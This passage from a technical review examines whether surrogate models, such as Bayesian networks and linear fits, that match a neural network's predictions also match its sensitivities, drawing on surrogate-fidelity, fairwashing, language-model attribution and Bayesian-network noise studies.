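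In the example with A and C, forcing A to +1 while C is −1 creates a combination that occurs naturally on 5% of images, so the network's response is informative. If A and C always agreed, every test that changed A alone would put the network in a state it had never been in. Copying values from real inputs doesn't solve this, because each value can occur naturally even if the combination never does.

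Researchers can at least measure how far an intervention moves the activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that altered activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the unaltered ones and were between 0.91 and 1.10 times as long. But different natural activations at the same position had a cosine similarity of at least 0.997 in most cases, so cosine similarity barely distinguishes one activation from another. A better argument in the same study is that interventions at a neighbouring token position caused similar shifts in the activations but had a very different effect on the model's stated confidence. If unnatural activations alone had produced the result, it should have appeared at both positions.

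*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) avoids part of the problem by defining faithfulness relative to a tolerance and a stated family of interventions, all of which must have been applied to the model during its training. It also keeps edits within the range of observed values. An ordinary image classifier is not trained on altered activations, so an engineer can apply only the limit on range. Moving a feature into a neighbouring interval, as Alshareef does in the surrogate, usually respects that limit for the feature itself. The engineer would still have to check how often real images combine the new value with the unchanged values of the other features.

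## Whether matching predictions imply matching sensitivities

Researchers usually report how closely a surrogate's predictions match the neural network's, but not whether it responds to input changes as the network does, because comparing outputs on a test set takes minutes and perturbing the network feature by feature takes much more work. "Fidelity" has several meanings, so whether a reported score supports any conclusion about sensitivities depends partly on what the researchers measured.

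### Measures of fidelity

| Measure | What the analyst compares | What a perfect score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | Each model's labels with the true labels | Whether the two models make the same mistakes |
| Label agreement | The two models' labels, input by input | How close each model is to changing its label |
| Output distance | The two models' probabilities, input by input | How either model responds to a change |
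| Attribution agreement | Scores for how much each feature contributed to an output | Whether the scoring method is right about either model |
| Sensitivity agreement | The changes in both outputs under the same perturbation | Perturbations that nobody has tried |

Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, give separate formulas for the first two. They call the accuracy gap "performance degradation" and, for classifiers, define it as

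2 × (accuracy of the original − accuracy of the surrogate) / (sum of the two accuracies).

Their "surrogate fidelity" is the fraction of inputs on which the two models choose the same label. The third measure uses a distance between probabilities, often the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Unlike label agreement, it distinguishes a surrogate that gives "stop" a probability of 0.51 from one that gives it 0.99.

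The first three all concern outputs. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) calls such measures functional and contrasts them with representational measures, which compare the activations of intermediate layers. It says that each kind gives only a partial view of how similar two networks are.

Each of these scores also depends on the inputs. Taylor, Louis and Mocko (2025), in *Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation*, illustrate this with the line y = x as a model of y = sin(x), which is good for small x and bad elsewhere. As x increases from zero, the line's slope becomes inaccurate sooner than its value does. At x = 0.5 the line is about 4% too high but 14% too steep, and at x = 1.57, where the sine curve is flat, the line still has a slope of one.

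### Equal accuracy without agreement

In the best predictive result for a Bayesian-network surrogate in Alshareef's thesis, the neural network classified 97.78% of 10,000 handwritten digits correctly and the surrogate 97.67%. Munoz and colleagues' formula gives a degradation of about 0.001 for this accuracy gap.

The network therefore made 222 mistakes and the surrogate 233. If the surrogate gives the same wrong label as the network on all 222 of those images, the two models disagree on only 11 images. If they never misclassify the same image, they disagree on 455, or 4.55% of the test set. The accuracies are compatible with either case. On the Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures, the network scored 89.03% and the surrogate 87.98%, so the disagreement could be anywhere from 1.05% to 22.99%.

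The upper end is a real possibility because Alshareef fills the surrogate's label table with true labels, so the fitting does not favor a surrogate that reproduces the network's mistakes.

In this experiment, the surrogate's accuracy also depends only on the label's table. Alshareef took up to five features from each of three layers, divided each feature into five intervals, and drew arrows to the label only from the deepest layer's features. To classify an image, she supplies the intervals of all the features. Once the label's parents are known, the other features give no further information about it, so the prediction comes from a single row of the label's table, which has 5⁵, or 3,125, rows if there are five parents. The accuracy would be the same if every other table in the surrogate were wrong. The accuracy of 97.67% shows that five coarse numbers from a layer near the output nearly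 determine the digit.

| Features per layer | MNIST surrogate | Fashion-MNIST surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.91% | 71.49% |
| 4 | 91.66% | 78.16% |
| 5 | 97.67% | 87.98% |
| Original network | 97.78% | 89.03% |

Alshareef derives importance weights from distances, and these weights use only the features' own tables. The accuracy depends only on the label's table, so high accuracy is not evidence that the numbers used to compute the weights are correct.

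Measuring label agreement directly would remove the uncertainty about shared mistakes, but a high score can still mislead. The same problem arises in knowledge distillation, in which researchers train one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) describes three hypothetical networks, trained independently, with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The second and third must agree on at least 70% of inputs, while the first and third can agree on at most 60%. The second network agrees with the third more often because it is more accurate, even though it is no more a copy of the third than the first is.

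To control for this, the researchers train a second teacher independently, distil a student from it in the same way, and check how often that student agrees with the first teacher. If it agrees as often as the first teacher's own student does, the agreement comes from good generalisation, not imitation. An engineer could do the same by training two networks from different random starting points and building a surrogate of each. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that even students trained to copy their teacher always agreed with it on less than 100% of the test data.

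### The surrogate under attack

Alshareef's second experiment comes closer to testing sensitivities, because it measures how both models respond to altered images. She used the more accurate MNIST network and the CIFAR-10 network from her importance experiments. The largest surrogate of each had nine features with four intervals, and all nine had arrows to the label. She attacked the neural networks with three algorithms, using 10,000 images per attack, and passed the resulting activations to the surrogates.

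On CIFAR-10, projected gradient descent cut the network's accuracy from 81.04% to 19.80% and the surrogate's from 63.02% to 39.07%. Alshareef concludes that the surrogate is more robust than the original network.

The surrogate's resistance to the attack may make it a better classifier, but it also makes it a poor description of the network. The network's accuracy fell by 61.24 percentage points and the surrogate's by 23.95, so an engineer who used the surrogate to estimate the network's loss would have understated it by more than half. The two models also gave different labels to at least 19.27% of the attacked images, since the surrogate classified 39.07% of them correctly and the network 19.80%.

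The surrogates also got the order of the attacks wrong. The table gives the accuracy lost to each attack, in percentage points.

| Attack | MNIST network | MNIST surrogate | CIFAR-10 network | CIFAR-10 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 6.71 | 8.57 | 59.02 | 32.52 |
| Projected gradient descent | 7.51 | 5.76 | 61.24 | 23.95 |
| DeepFool | 9.99 | 5.48 | 58.09 | 22.77 |

On MNIST, the order of the attacks by harm is exactly reversed between the network and the surrogate, with DeepFool harming the network most and the surrogate least. On CIFAR-10, the fast gradient sign method harmed the surrogate most and projected gradient descent harmed the network most, although the network's three losses are close together.

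The claim that the surrogate is robust is doubtful because every attack was aimed at the neural network. Alshareef suggests that the surrogate is harder to attack because its intervals make it difficult to differentiate, but she did not attack it. The label's table had 4⁹ (262,144) rows, several times the number of training images in either dataset, so more than three-quarters of the rows were empty. Some of the surrogate's labels may be artefacts of these empty rows.

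The results of the first experiment are more favourable. Under the fast gradient sign attack, the MNIST network lost 37.33 percentage points of accuracy and its most accurate surrogate lost 33.84. On Fashion-MNIST the losses were 43.90 and 40.09. The less accurate surrogates lost less, 26.21 points for the smallest MNIST one, so surrogates whose predictions were closer to the network's also responded more like it to the attack. This is partly because a classifier that starts with lower accuracy has less accuracy to lose. As in her detection experiment, an attack also shifts many features at once, so the total loss doesn't test how the features are ranked.

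Alshareef expects that a larger surrogate might lose its robustness as it behaves more like the neural network. If so, robustness to the network's adversarial examples is partly a sign of low fidelity. The surrogate could still serve as the safety monitor she proposes, since a monitor is useful when it disagrees with a network under attack.

### High fidelity and lower accuracy

The opposite mismatch also occurs, in which a surrogate agrees closely with the network but predicts the world badly. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, studied the simplest kind of surrogate, a weighted sum of the inputs. His linearity score is the share of the variance in a network's outputs that the best such sum reproduces:

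linearity score = 1 − (mean squared difference between network and surrogate) / (variance of the network's outputs).

Eshbaugh trained a small network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted one linear model, the surrogate, to the network's outputs and another to the actual costs. The surrogate had a score of 0.92, but it explained only 67% of the variance in actual costs. The network explained 87%, and the linear model fitted to the costs explained 78%. Eshbaugh concludes that the network's advantage over a simple model came from the part of its behaviour that the surrogate missed.

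The gap between 78% and 67% is a little odd. If both linear models are least-squares fits to the same sample, it means that a linear correction to the network's outputs would have removed most of its remaining error. Either the network was poorly fitted or the models used different samples. Whatever the explanation, a linear surrogate assigns each input only one slope. If the effect of one input depends on another, that dependence is in the 8% of variance that the surrogate leaves out, and a score of 0.92 doesn't show whether it exists.

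Eshbaugh's other real dataset consists of California house prices. He trained a network only on the middle 80% of incomes and tested it across all incomes. The linearity score was about 0.65 both in the middle range and among the highest incomes. Despite this similar fidelity, the surrogate predicted prices less accurately than the network in the middle range, where its typical error was 0.199 larger, and more accurately among the highest incomes, where its typical error was 0.086 smaller. Among the lowest incomes, the linearity score fell to 0.289.

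An engineer who wants to know what the network does should prefer a surrogate that copies its errors. It is risky to read a faithful surrogate as an account of what drives house prices, because it may repeat those errors. A fidelity of 0.65 in the middle range would also have been a poor basis for claims about the network's behaviour at low incomes.

### Close values and different slopes

Suppose now that the surrogate's outputs match the network's to within some small error e, for every value of a feature x and not only on average. Its slopes can still be badly wrong. Let f(x) be the network's output, and let the surrogate's be

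g(x) = f(x) + e·sin(x/e²).

A sine lies between −1 and 1, so the added term, e·sin(x/e²), changes the output by at most e. Its derivative is (1/e)·cos(x/e²), so the slopes can differ by up to 1/e. With e = 0.01, the outputs agree to within one percentage point, but the slopes can differ by 100. Reducing e brings the outputs closer together while increasing the maximum difference between the slopes.

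Such a surrogate oscillates extremely fast, and a bound on the second derivative of the difference between the models rules it out. Let h = g − f, and suppose that |h| ≤ e and |h″| ≤ M everywhere. Then the slope error, |h′|, is at most √(2eM).

The proof takes a few lines. Say that h has slope s > 0 at some point. The slope can't fall faster than M per unit of x, so it stays positive for a distance of at least s/M on either side. Over that stretch h rises by at least the area of a triangle with base 2s/M and height s, which is s²/M. But h always lies between −e and e, so it can't rise by more than 2e. Hence s² ≤ 2eM. (A negative slope works the same way. Near the end of a feature's range, where there is room on only one side, the limit is 2√(eM).)

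If M is 2 and e is 0.01, the slope error is at most 0.2, so a surrogate slope of 0.7 means the network's slope is between 0.5 and 0.9. Because the bound scales with the square root of e, making it ten times tighter requires the outputs to match a hundred times more closely. The analyst can estimate e from a test set, but not M.

The guarantee isn't available for a Bayesian network with intervals. The surrogate's output stays constant within each interval and jumps at the cuts between them, so its slope is zero almost everywhere, whatever the neural network's slope is. The analyst has to compare finite changes instead, such as a move from one interval to the next. As with the bound d + d′ on log-odds, the changes in the two models' outputs differ by at most 2e if the outputs match to within e both before and after the move, but the analyst has usually checked the match only on unaltered images.

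Sensitivities that average over all inputs are easier to guarantee. Engineers who build surrogates for slow simulations often use Sobol' indices, which give the share of the output's variance that comes from a chosen set of inputs. *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels* (2019) proves that the error in such an index is at most proportional to the fraction of the output's standard deviation that the surrogate leaves unexplained. This is because an index is computed by averaging, which cannot enlarge an error the way differentiating to find a slope can.

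This is the best mathematical argument for trusting a surrogate that predicts well, but it requires a very good fit. A surrogate that explains 92% of the variance leaves √0.08, or 28%, of the standard deviation unexplained, and one that explains 99% still leaves 10%. The standard indices also assume that the inputs vary independently, which hidden features in a neural network generally don't.

*Confidence intervals for sensitivity indices using reduced-basis metamodels* (2011) computes lower and upper limits for the full model's sensitivity index using only runs of the surrogate. The method requires a guaranteed bound on the surrogate's error at each sampled input, and it gives no limits if the errors are too large. Alshareef's surrogates come without such a bound.

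### The same outputs on all the data

In practice, an analyst observes matching predictions only on data. Because images lie near a surface with relatively few dimensions, two models can make the same predictions everywhere on that surface but different ones just off it.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, prove that for any classifier and almost any choice of gradients, there is another classifier that has those gradients and gives the same outputs on all the data. A gradient lists the slope of the output with respect to each input. Agreement on the data fixes only the slopes along the surface on which the data lie. Since most directions lead off that surface, most of the gradient is unconstrained.

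Their simplest example is a bank that scores loan applicants by gender and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The bank adds taxes paid as a third input with a weight of zero. If taxes are always 40% of income, then 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, so the bank can add 1,000 times that quantity to the score without changing any decisions. The weights on gender, income and taxes are now 0.9, 400.1 and −1,000, and someone who reads them as measures of importance would conclude that gender hardly matters. Anders and colleagues obtained similar results with image classifiers by training a network to keep its outputs while producing an explanation they had chosen.

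Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) prove in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* that matching labels don't imply matching gradients. They start with a two-class classifier that chooses its label by the sign of a score, and any other bounded, reasonably smooth function. In each region where the classifier gives one label, they add a constant to the function so that it has the right sign. The resulting function gives the same label as the classifier at every point, but away from the boundaries between regions it has the gradient of the unrelated function, because adding a constant doesn't change the gradient.

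Both proofs use deliberately constructed models. Ordinary training might never produce anything so extreme, but it does produce milder versions of the problem. Black and colleagues trained networks that differed only in their random starting values or in one training example. On a dataset of German credit records, pairs with similar accuracy shared on average fewer than two of their five most important features.

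This is a problem for anyone who validates a surrogate by its accuracy. These credit networks have similar accuracy, so a surrogate that is about as accurate as one is about as accurate as the rest. But its single ranking of the features can't be right for all of them, because their own rankings differ so much.

### Language models that agree on answers but not on reasons

The most thorough measurements come from language models. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked when researchers can use a model with public weights to explain one they can reach only through a company's interface. Their surrogate is another large network, not a Bayesian network, and nobody fitted it to the target.

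They compared eleven models: four sizes of Qwen 2.5, four Llama models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They had to leave out the GPT-5 and Claude families because those models don't provide the probabilities of their output tokens. Their main benchmark, BoolQ, has 3,270 prompts, each with a passage and a question to answer "true" or "false". For each prompt they recorded the log-odds of "true" against "false", which requires only two probabilities. Then they deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded the change in the log-odds, which they call the sentence's attribution. They made 27,516 deletions per model.

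Their score is r², the squared correlation between two models' numbers. If r² is one, either model's numbers can be calculated exactly from the other's by rescaling and adding a constant. Prediction fidelity is r² for the log-odds, and attribution fidelity is r² for the changes. This table gives the median over all 55 pairs of models. ANLI and RACE have more than two possible answers, so for them Chlenski and colleagues used a generalisation of r² whose values are not comparable with the others.

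| Benchmark | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, deleting sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| BoolQ, deleting single words | 0.719 | 0.168 |
| WinoGrande | 0.224 | 0.152 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 0.531 | 0.308 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 0.443 | 0.265 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 0.520 | 0.291 |
| RACE | 0.791 | 0.334 |

Prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity in 360 of the 385 comparisons. Random variation between runs doesn't explain the gap. Five repeat runs of every model showed that this variation alone would still allow an attribution fidelity of at least 0.913 on BoolQ.

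The two columns are not simple to compare, however, because on BoolQ a model's log-odds form two clusters, one for passages where the answer is "true" and one for "false". Two models that mostly get the answers right will have a high correlation for that reason alone. When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at questions whose answer is "true", prediction fidelity fell to 0.498 and attribution fidelity was 0.428. For "false", the figures were 0.407 and 0.429. Among questions that both models answered correctly, attribution fidelity was higher than prediction fidelity, at 0.559 against 0.214 for "true" and 0.508 against 0.197 for "false".

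The headline result therefore depends largely on what prediction fidelity measures. Much of the 0.718 reflects agreement on the answer, and little reflects agreement on the level of confidence. The same would apply to a surrogate of an image classifier whose outputs are mostly close to zero or one.

Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing between surrogates, although a high score does not guarantee that a surrogate is good enough. Across the 55 pairs, its rank correlation with attribution fidelity was 0.94, so the pairs that agreed best on answers were nearly always those that agreed best on the effects of deletions.

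Matching internals turned out to be no substitute. In these models the attribution is a product:

change in log-odds = (size of the change in the final layer's activations) × (its alignment with the direction that separates "true" from "false") × (a constant for each model).

For the five models with accessible internals, deleting a sentence changed two models' activations by similar amounts (median r² of 0.843 for size), but the shifts towards or away from "true" were much less similar (median r² of 0.201 for alignment). The similarity in size is partly an artefact of including the instructions, since deleting one changes every model's activations a lot. For sentences of the passage alone, the median r² for size was 0.599.

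Attention patterns, which show how much weight a model gives to each earlier token, agreed even better, with an r² of 0.904 when averaged over the model. But one model's attention explained only 0.2% of the variation in another's attributions, or about 20% when the signs of the attributions were ignored. Chlenski and colleagues conclude that neither similar predictions nor similar internals imply similar attributions.

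They also tried a different perturbation, rewriting the system prompt, which gives the model general instructions before the question. On ANLI, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two models from the same company, had a prediction fidelity of 0.84 under the rewritten prompts. But the r² between the shifts those prompts caused in their answers was 0.095, so one model's shifts were almost useless for predicting the other's.

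Some of these scores may overstate how well the surrogate matches the target. Because r² ignores scale, a surrogate whose responses are all three times too large can still score 1. The matched test of sign, order and size would reveal this error. The scores also don't transfer directly to Bayesian-network surrogates, which analysts build from the target's own activations. These surrogates might do better for that reason, or worse because they keep so little of the target.

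Agreement varied widely between prompts around these averages, and Chlenski and colleagues found a way to predict the differences. For each prompt, they measured how strongly the surrogate's answer depended on a single sentence of the passage. With Qwen 2.5-14B as the surrogate and GPT-4o as the target, the two models had the same most influential sentence on 82% of the prompts in the top third by this measure, and on 47% of the rest. In the top third, chance would give 29%, and picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question gives 63%. The pattern held for all six closed or remotely hosted targets and for a second surrogate.

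The surrogate was no better at identifying the target's top sentence when it was more confident. Qwen identified that sentence 57% of the time on the third of prompts where it was most confident, and 61% of the time on the others.

The method also worked much better for "true" answers, which usually rest on one sentence, than for "false" ones, which often rest on something the passage doesn't mention. And it failed on most of the cases a safety engineer would want explained. When a target answered wrongly and Qwen made the same mistake, the two models shared a top sentence on 66–80% of the top-third prompts, depending on the target. When the target was wrong and Qwen was right, the figure was 40–49%, no better than on the prompts the method had set aside as unreliable.

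## Whether errors in the probability tables shrink or grow

A surrogate's sensitivities come from its probability tables, so errors in the tables cause errors in the sensitivities. In the 1990s, researchers on medical Bayesian networks found that large errors in the entries often did little harm to a diagnosis. Later researchers found small errors that did a lot of harm. The other fault a surrogate can have is a missing arrow, which more data doesn't fix.

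### Splitting the error in two

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures both faults together. Let P be the distribution that the original network produces over feature intervals and labels, and let Q be the surrogate's distribution. The divergence is

D(P, Q) = sum over all states of P(state) × ln(P(state) / Q(state)),

which is zero only if the two distributions agree on every state.

To split it, take a third distribution R, which has the surrogate's graph but perfect tables, as if the analyst had counted an unlimited stream of images. For every state,

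ln(P/Q) = ln(P/R) + ln(R/Q).

Now average both sides over the states, weighted by P. The average of ln(P/R) is D(P, R), the error that remains even with perfect tables, so it comes entirely from missing dependencies. Since R and Q are both products with one entry from each table, ln(R/Q) is a sum over tables, and its average is

sum over all rows of P(row) × D(true row, surrogate's row),

where P(row) is how often the parents take that row's combination of values. This is the error from wrong entries. Neither part can be negative, so one can't cancel the other.

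The invented example with A, B₁ and B₂ illustrates the split. The network produces only four of the eight combinations, but the surrogate treats B₁ and B₂ as independent given A. Suppose the analyst has also entered 0.6 instead of 0.5 for the probability that B₁ is +1 when A is +1.

| A, B₁, B₂ | Original network (P) | Perfect tables (R) | Surrogate (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.15 |
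| +1, −1, −1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| −1, +1, −1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| −1, −1, +1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| The other four, together | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The missing dependence contributes ln(0.25/0.125) = 0.693 to the total divergence. The wrong row has a divergence of 0.020 and applies to half of the images, so it contributes 0.010. Correcting that row would remove about 1.5% of the total of 0.703.

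### The cost of deleting an arrow

The same calculation shows how much deleting any single arrow raises the divergence. If the analyst deletes an arrow and refills the child's table, rows that differed only in the deleted parent's value merge into one. The divergence rises by the average divergence between the old rows and the merged row. This increase is called the conditional mutual information.

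On the stop-sign chain, deleting the arrow from A to B replaces the entries 0.9 and 0.2 with their weighted average, 0.48. The KL divergence between the original and the pruned network is 0.4 × 0.401 + 0.6 × 0.170 = 0.26 nats. The overall probability of "stop" stays at 0.436, so checking it would not detect the deletion. But P(Y = stop | A = high) falls from 0.73 to 0.436, and the label's sensitivity to A drops to zero.

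Deleting an arrow can also produce a small divergence and still matter a great deal for rare images. If A were high on only 1% of images, deleting the arrow would produce a divergence of just 0.011, because the divergence gives a rare row little weight. But P(Y = stop | A = high) would fall from 0.73 to 0.245.

Silja Renooij has studied removing an arrow as a change to table entries, which lets an analyst use sensitivity functions to track how the removal affects a query. Arthur Choi and Adnan Darwiche have worked on deletion methods that account for the observed evidence, since an arrow that hardly matters for one set of observations may be essential for another.

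Berthier and colleagues' construction leaves out every arrow within a layer and every arrow that skips a chosen layer. An analyst can use the training images to estimate how much information each omission loses, but chance makes the estimate positive even when the true loss is zero. For two features with five intervals each and 160 images in a row of the probability table, chance adds about 16/(2 × 160) = 0.05 to the estimate. With ten intervals each, 20 images would have to cover 100 cells, and the estimate would mostly reflect chance.

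### Noise in medical networks

Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013) provide the best-known evidence that errors in the table entries shrink, in *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*, first presented in 1996. They took three networks for liver and bile disease from a larger medical model, with two, three and four diseases and 42, 146 and 245 variables respectively. They generated artificial patients from the full model, so they knew each patient's diseases, and revealed the findings in five phases, from the first complaints to biopsy results.

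They then added random noise to the log-odds of the entries. They used logarithms to base 10, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 typically multiplies or divides the odds by ten. An entry of 0.8 could easily become 0.29 or 0.98. They tried standard deviations of 1, 2 and 3 on three kinds of entry separately:

- links, the probability that a disease causes a finding
- leaks, the probability that a finding appears without any of the modelled causes
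- priors, the probability of each disease before any findings.

Ten noisy copies for each combination, plus the originals, made 273 networks and 291,200 runs. The score was the average probability that a network gave to the true state of each disease. It was 0.978 without noise and with all the findings. Noise in the links lowered it most, but Henrion and colleagues describe the losses as surprisingly small for such extreme noise. Noise in the leaks and priors caused a sharp decline only at a standard deviation of 3.

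A companion paper, *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities* by Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues (1996), tested coarser changes. Reducing diseases and findings from four values (absent, mild, moderate and severe) to two had no significant effect, and patients with diseases outside the network lowered performance only modestly. If the first result also held for surrogates, analysts could use fewer intervals and have more images for estimating each row of a probability table. It may not hold, because "absent" and "present" are natural categories, whereas the boundary between two intervals of a hidden feature can fall anywhere.

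One reason for the robustness is that random errors partly cancel. Another is that a patient with many findings usually has a disease probability close to zero or one, where noise changes it little. Chan and Darwiche later explained this mathematically by showing that the limit on the slope shrinks as the query probability approaches zero or one.

The noise also had an effect that doesn't cancel out. Suppose a finding appears with a probability of 0.01 without the disease, and the disease causes it with a probability of 0.5. Seeing the finding then multiplies the odds of the disease by 50. If noise turns the 0.5 into 0.05 or 0.95 equally often, the factor becomes 6 or 95, with a geometric average of 24. Noise in the links therefore weakens the evidence on average, which is why it made the networks miss diseases but had no detectable effect on patients without them.

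### What the average score conceals

The third reason for the robustness is the score itself, and here the evidence is weaker than it seems. In an example from Henrion and colleagues, 70% of a group of patients have a disease. One system gives every patient a probability of 0.7. Another gives a randomly chosen half a probability of 1 and the rest 0.4. Both have the same average score, 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 (the paper has 0.56, an addition error).

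A doctor who treats every patient whose probability of illness is above 0.5 would treat the whole group under the first system. Under the second, she would send half of the group home, even though most of that half are ill. Henrion and colleagues acknowledge that their score can reward a noisy network for disagreeing with the noise-free one. They also caution that networks may be more sensitive to errors if they are used for prediction instead of diagnosis, or if their tables are not built, as theirs were, from a formula with one link per cause.

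In *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, Kipersztok and Wang (2001) objected to the average score and proposed using the order of the most probable causes instead. In preliminary experiments on three networks for diagnosing aeroplane faults, they found that some were more sensitive than researchers had believed.

The most direct follow-up, *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters* (Oniśko and Druzdzel, 2024), repeated the 1996 experiment on Hepar II, a 70-variable network for liver disease with records of 699 real patients. The average probability of the true diagnosis again held up, and even rose as the noise increased. For individual patients, however, the order of the diagnoses changed.

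They then measured the share of correct diagnoses in eight medical networks. Accuracy fell with noise in all eight, though they judged that noise with a standard deviation below about 0.2 did little harm. That limit is approximate because they tested the noise in steps of 0.5. Noise did the least harm when it pushed probabilities towards zero and one, and the most when it pushed them towards equality. Errors in the disease's immediate neighbourhood in the graph usually mattered more than errors elsewhere.

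These experiments all test answers, not sensitivities. Noise can leave every diagnosis unchanged and still alter how much each finding contributes to it.

### When small errors grow

Conditioning on improbable evidence enlarges errors because it divides by the evidence's small probability. In Chan and Darwiche's fire-alarm network, the probability that someone reports people leaving the building but nobody sees smoke is 2.2%. Given this evidence, the probability that someone tampered with the alarm is 0.50. Lowering the probability of a false report from 0.01 to 0.0047 raises the probability of tampering to 0.65, a change 28 times as large as the change in the false-report probability.

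The direction of an error can also matter. In *Towards Uncertainty Analysis of Bayesian Networks*, Van der Gaag, Kuijper and colleagues use a small fictitious network in which either a brain tumour or high blood calcium can cause a coma. A patient might have high calcium but not be in a coma. The table gives a 0.8 probability of coma for someone with high calcium and no tumour.

| Entry for a coma with high calcium and no tumour | Probability of a tumour in this patient |
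|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.09 |
| 0.80 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 |

An entry that is too high therefore causes a much larger error than one that is too low. If the entry were exactly 1, only a patient with a tumour could have avoided a coma, because the network gives tumour patients a 20% chance of avoiding it.

When a decision depends on a threshold, even a small error in a query can change the decision. If a query is at 0.499 and its slope with respect to a table entry is only 0.1, raising the entry by a little over 0.01 takes the query past 0.5 and changes the most likely label. A query at 0.9 with a slope of one would need a change of about 0.4. A small slope therefore doesn't guarantee that the label will stay the same. For models that reuse the same tables at every step, Charitos and van der Gaag show that the values of an entry that leave a decision unchanged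 can form several separate ranges, so the decision can change and then change back as the entry increases.

Surrogates of image classifiers often combine extreme entries with queries close to a threshold, and adversarial images add improbable combinations of features.

### How many images support each row

The errors in a surrogate's tables arise because the analyst estimates the entries by counting images. If n images match a row, an entry with true probability p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), or roughly 1/√(np(1 − p)) in log-odds. Alshareef and colleagues used 20,000 images, three features per layer, and five or ten intervals. The last line of the table covers the nine-parent label table in Alshareef's thesis, which was filled from the 60,000 MNIST training images.

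| Parents and intervals | Rows | Images per row, on average | Standard error at p = 0.9 | In log-odds | In log-odds, base 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 parents, 5 intervals | 125 | 160 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| 3 parents, 10 intervals | 1,000 | 20 | 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| 9 parents, 4 intervals | 262,144 | 0.23 | no usable estimate | no usable estimate | no usable estimate |

The final column gives the noise on the scale used in the medical experiments. With five intervals, the noise is within the range that Oniśko and Druzdzel found nearly harmless to accuracy, but with ten it is outside that range. These figures are averages, however, and some rows have hundreds of images while others have none.

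The divergence behaves similarly. When rows are well filled, estimating the entries by counting adds about k/(2N) to the divergence, where k is the number of free entries and N is the number of images. The nine-feature surrogate with five intervals has 3,012 free entries, so errors in them add about 3,012/40,000 = 0.075. With ten intervals, it has 54,027 free entries and the approximation no longer holds.

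Sensitivities need more data than predictions do because they depend on differences between rows. Suppose that moving a feature into the next interval changes the probability of a child's value from 0.45 to 0.55, and that each row has 20 images. Each probability has a standard error of 0.11, and the standard error of their difference is 0.16. This is larger than the effect of 0.10, so the analyst couldn't be sure of the effect's sign.

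Averaging reduces the error considerably. With three parents of ten intervals each, the average effect of moving one parent between two neighbouring intervals is calculated from 100 pairs of rows, one for each combination of the other two parents. If the images were evenly spread across the rows, this average would have a standard error of only 0.016. An engineer can therefore trust a feature's average effect across the dataset much more than its effect on a particular image.

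Perturbing a feature also tends to move images from rows with many images to rows with few. In the earlier example with 100 images, 36 had a high A and a high B, and only four had a high A and a low B. Changing B from high to low in those 36 images replaces a probability estimated from 36 images with one estimated from four, which raises the relative standard error from about 13% to about 49%. The features most closely tied to their neighbours get the highest scores, and their scores depend most on such rare combinations.

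### Empty rows and smoothing

Some surrogates have empty rows by design. Alshareef and colleagues ran part of their experiments with an extra interval at each end of every feature. This turns ten intervals into twelve, so a table with three parents has 1,728 rows. At least 728 of them must be empty, because no training image reaches the extra intervals. When Algorithm 1 moves a feature from the outermost ordinary interval into an extra one, it can only use entries that are not based on any training image.

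The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a small constant to every count, so an empty row gives every value the same probability. This avoids division by zero but can create sensitivities that the data don't support. Suppose a row of the label's table gives the digit 7 a probability of 0.9, and the neighbouring row is empty. Changing the feature's value to select the empty row lowers the probability of 7 to 0.1, a change of 0.8 that reflects only the convention for empty rows.

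Smoothing also distorts rows that have images. If 18 of a row's 20 images fall in one of ten intervals, the raw frequency is 0.90. Adding one to each count gives 19/30, or 0.63, while adding 0.1 gives 18.1/21, or 0.86. Heavy smoothing pushes probabilities towards equality, the kind of error that did the most harm in Oniśko and Druzdzel's experiments. Without smoothing, sparse rows tend to err towards zero and one. Those errors did less harm to accuracy in the experiments, but an entry that is wrongly zero makes the Chan-Darwiche distance infinite.

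An analyst can test for this problem with little computation by refilling the tables with several smoothing constants and recomputing the ranking. If the top feature changes, the ranking depends on the constant. It also helps to record the fraction of perturbed images that fall in rows with fewer than, say, ten training images.

### Changing one entry at a time

Most sensitivity analyses change one entry and hold the rest fixed, although every entry in a table estimated from counts is uncertain. In the stop-sign chain, the overall probability of "stop" is 0.436. Raising any one of the five entries by 0.05 changes this probability by at most 0.026, so "other" remains the most likely label. Raising all five by 0.05 increases it to 0.546, which makes "stop" the most likely label.

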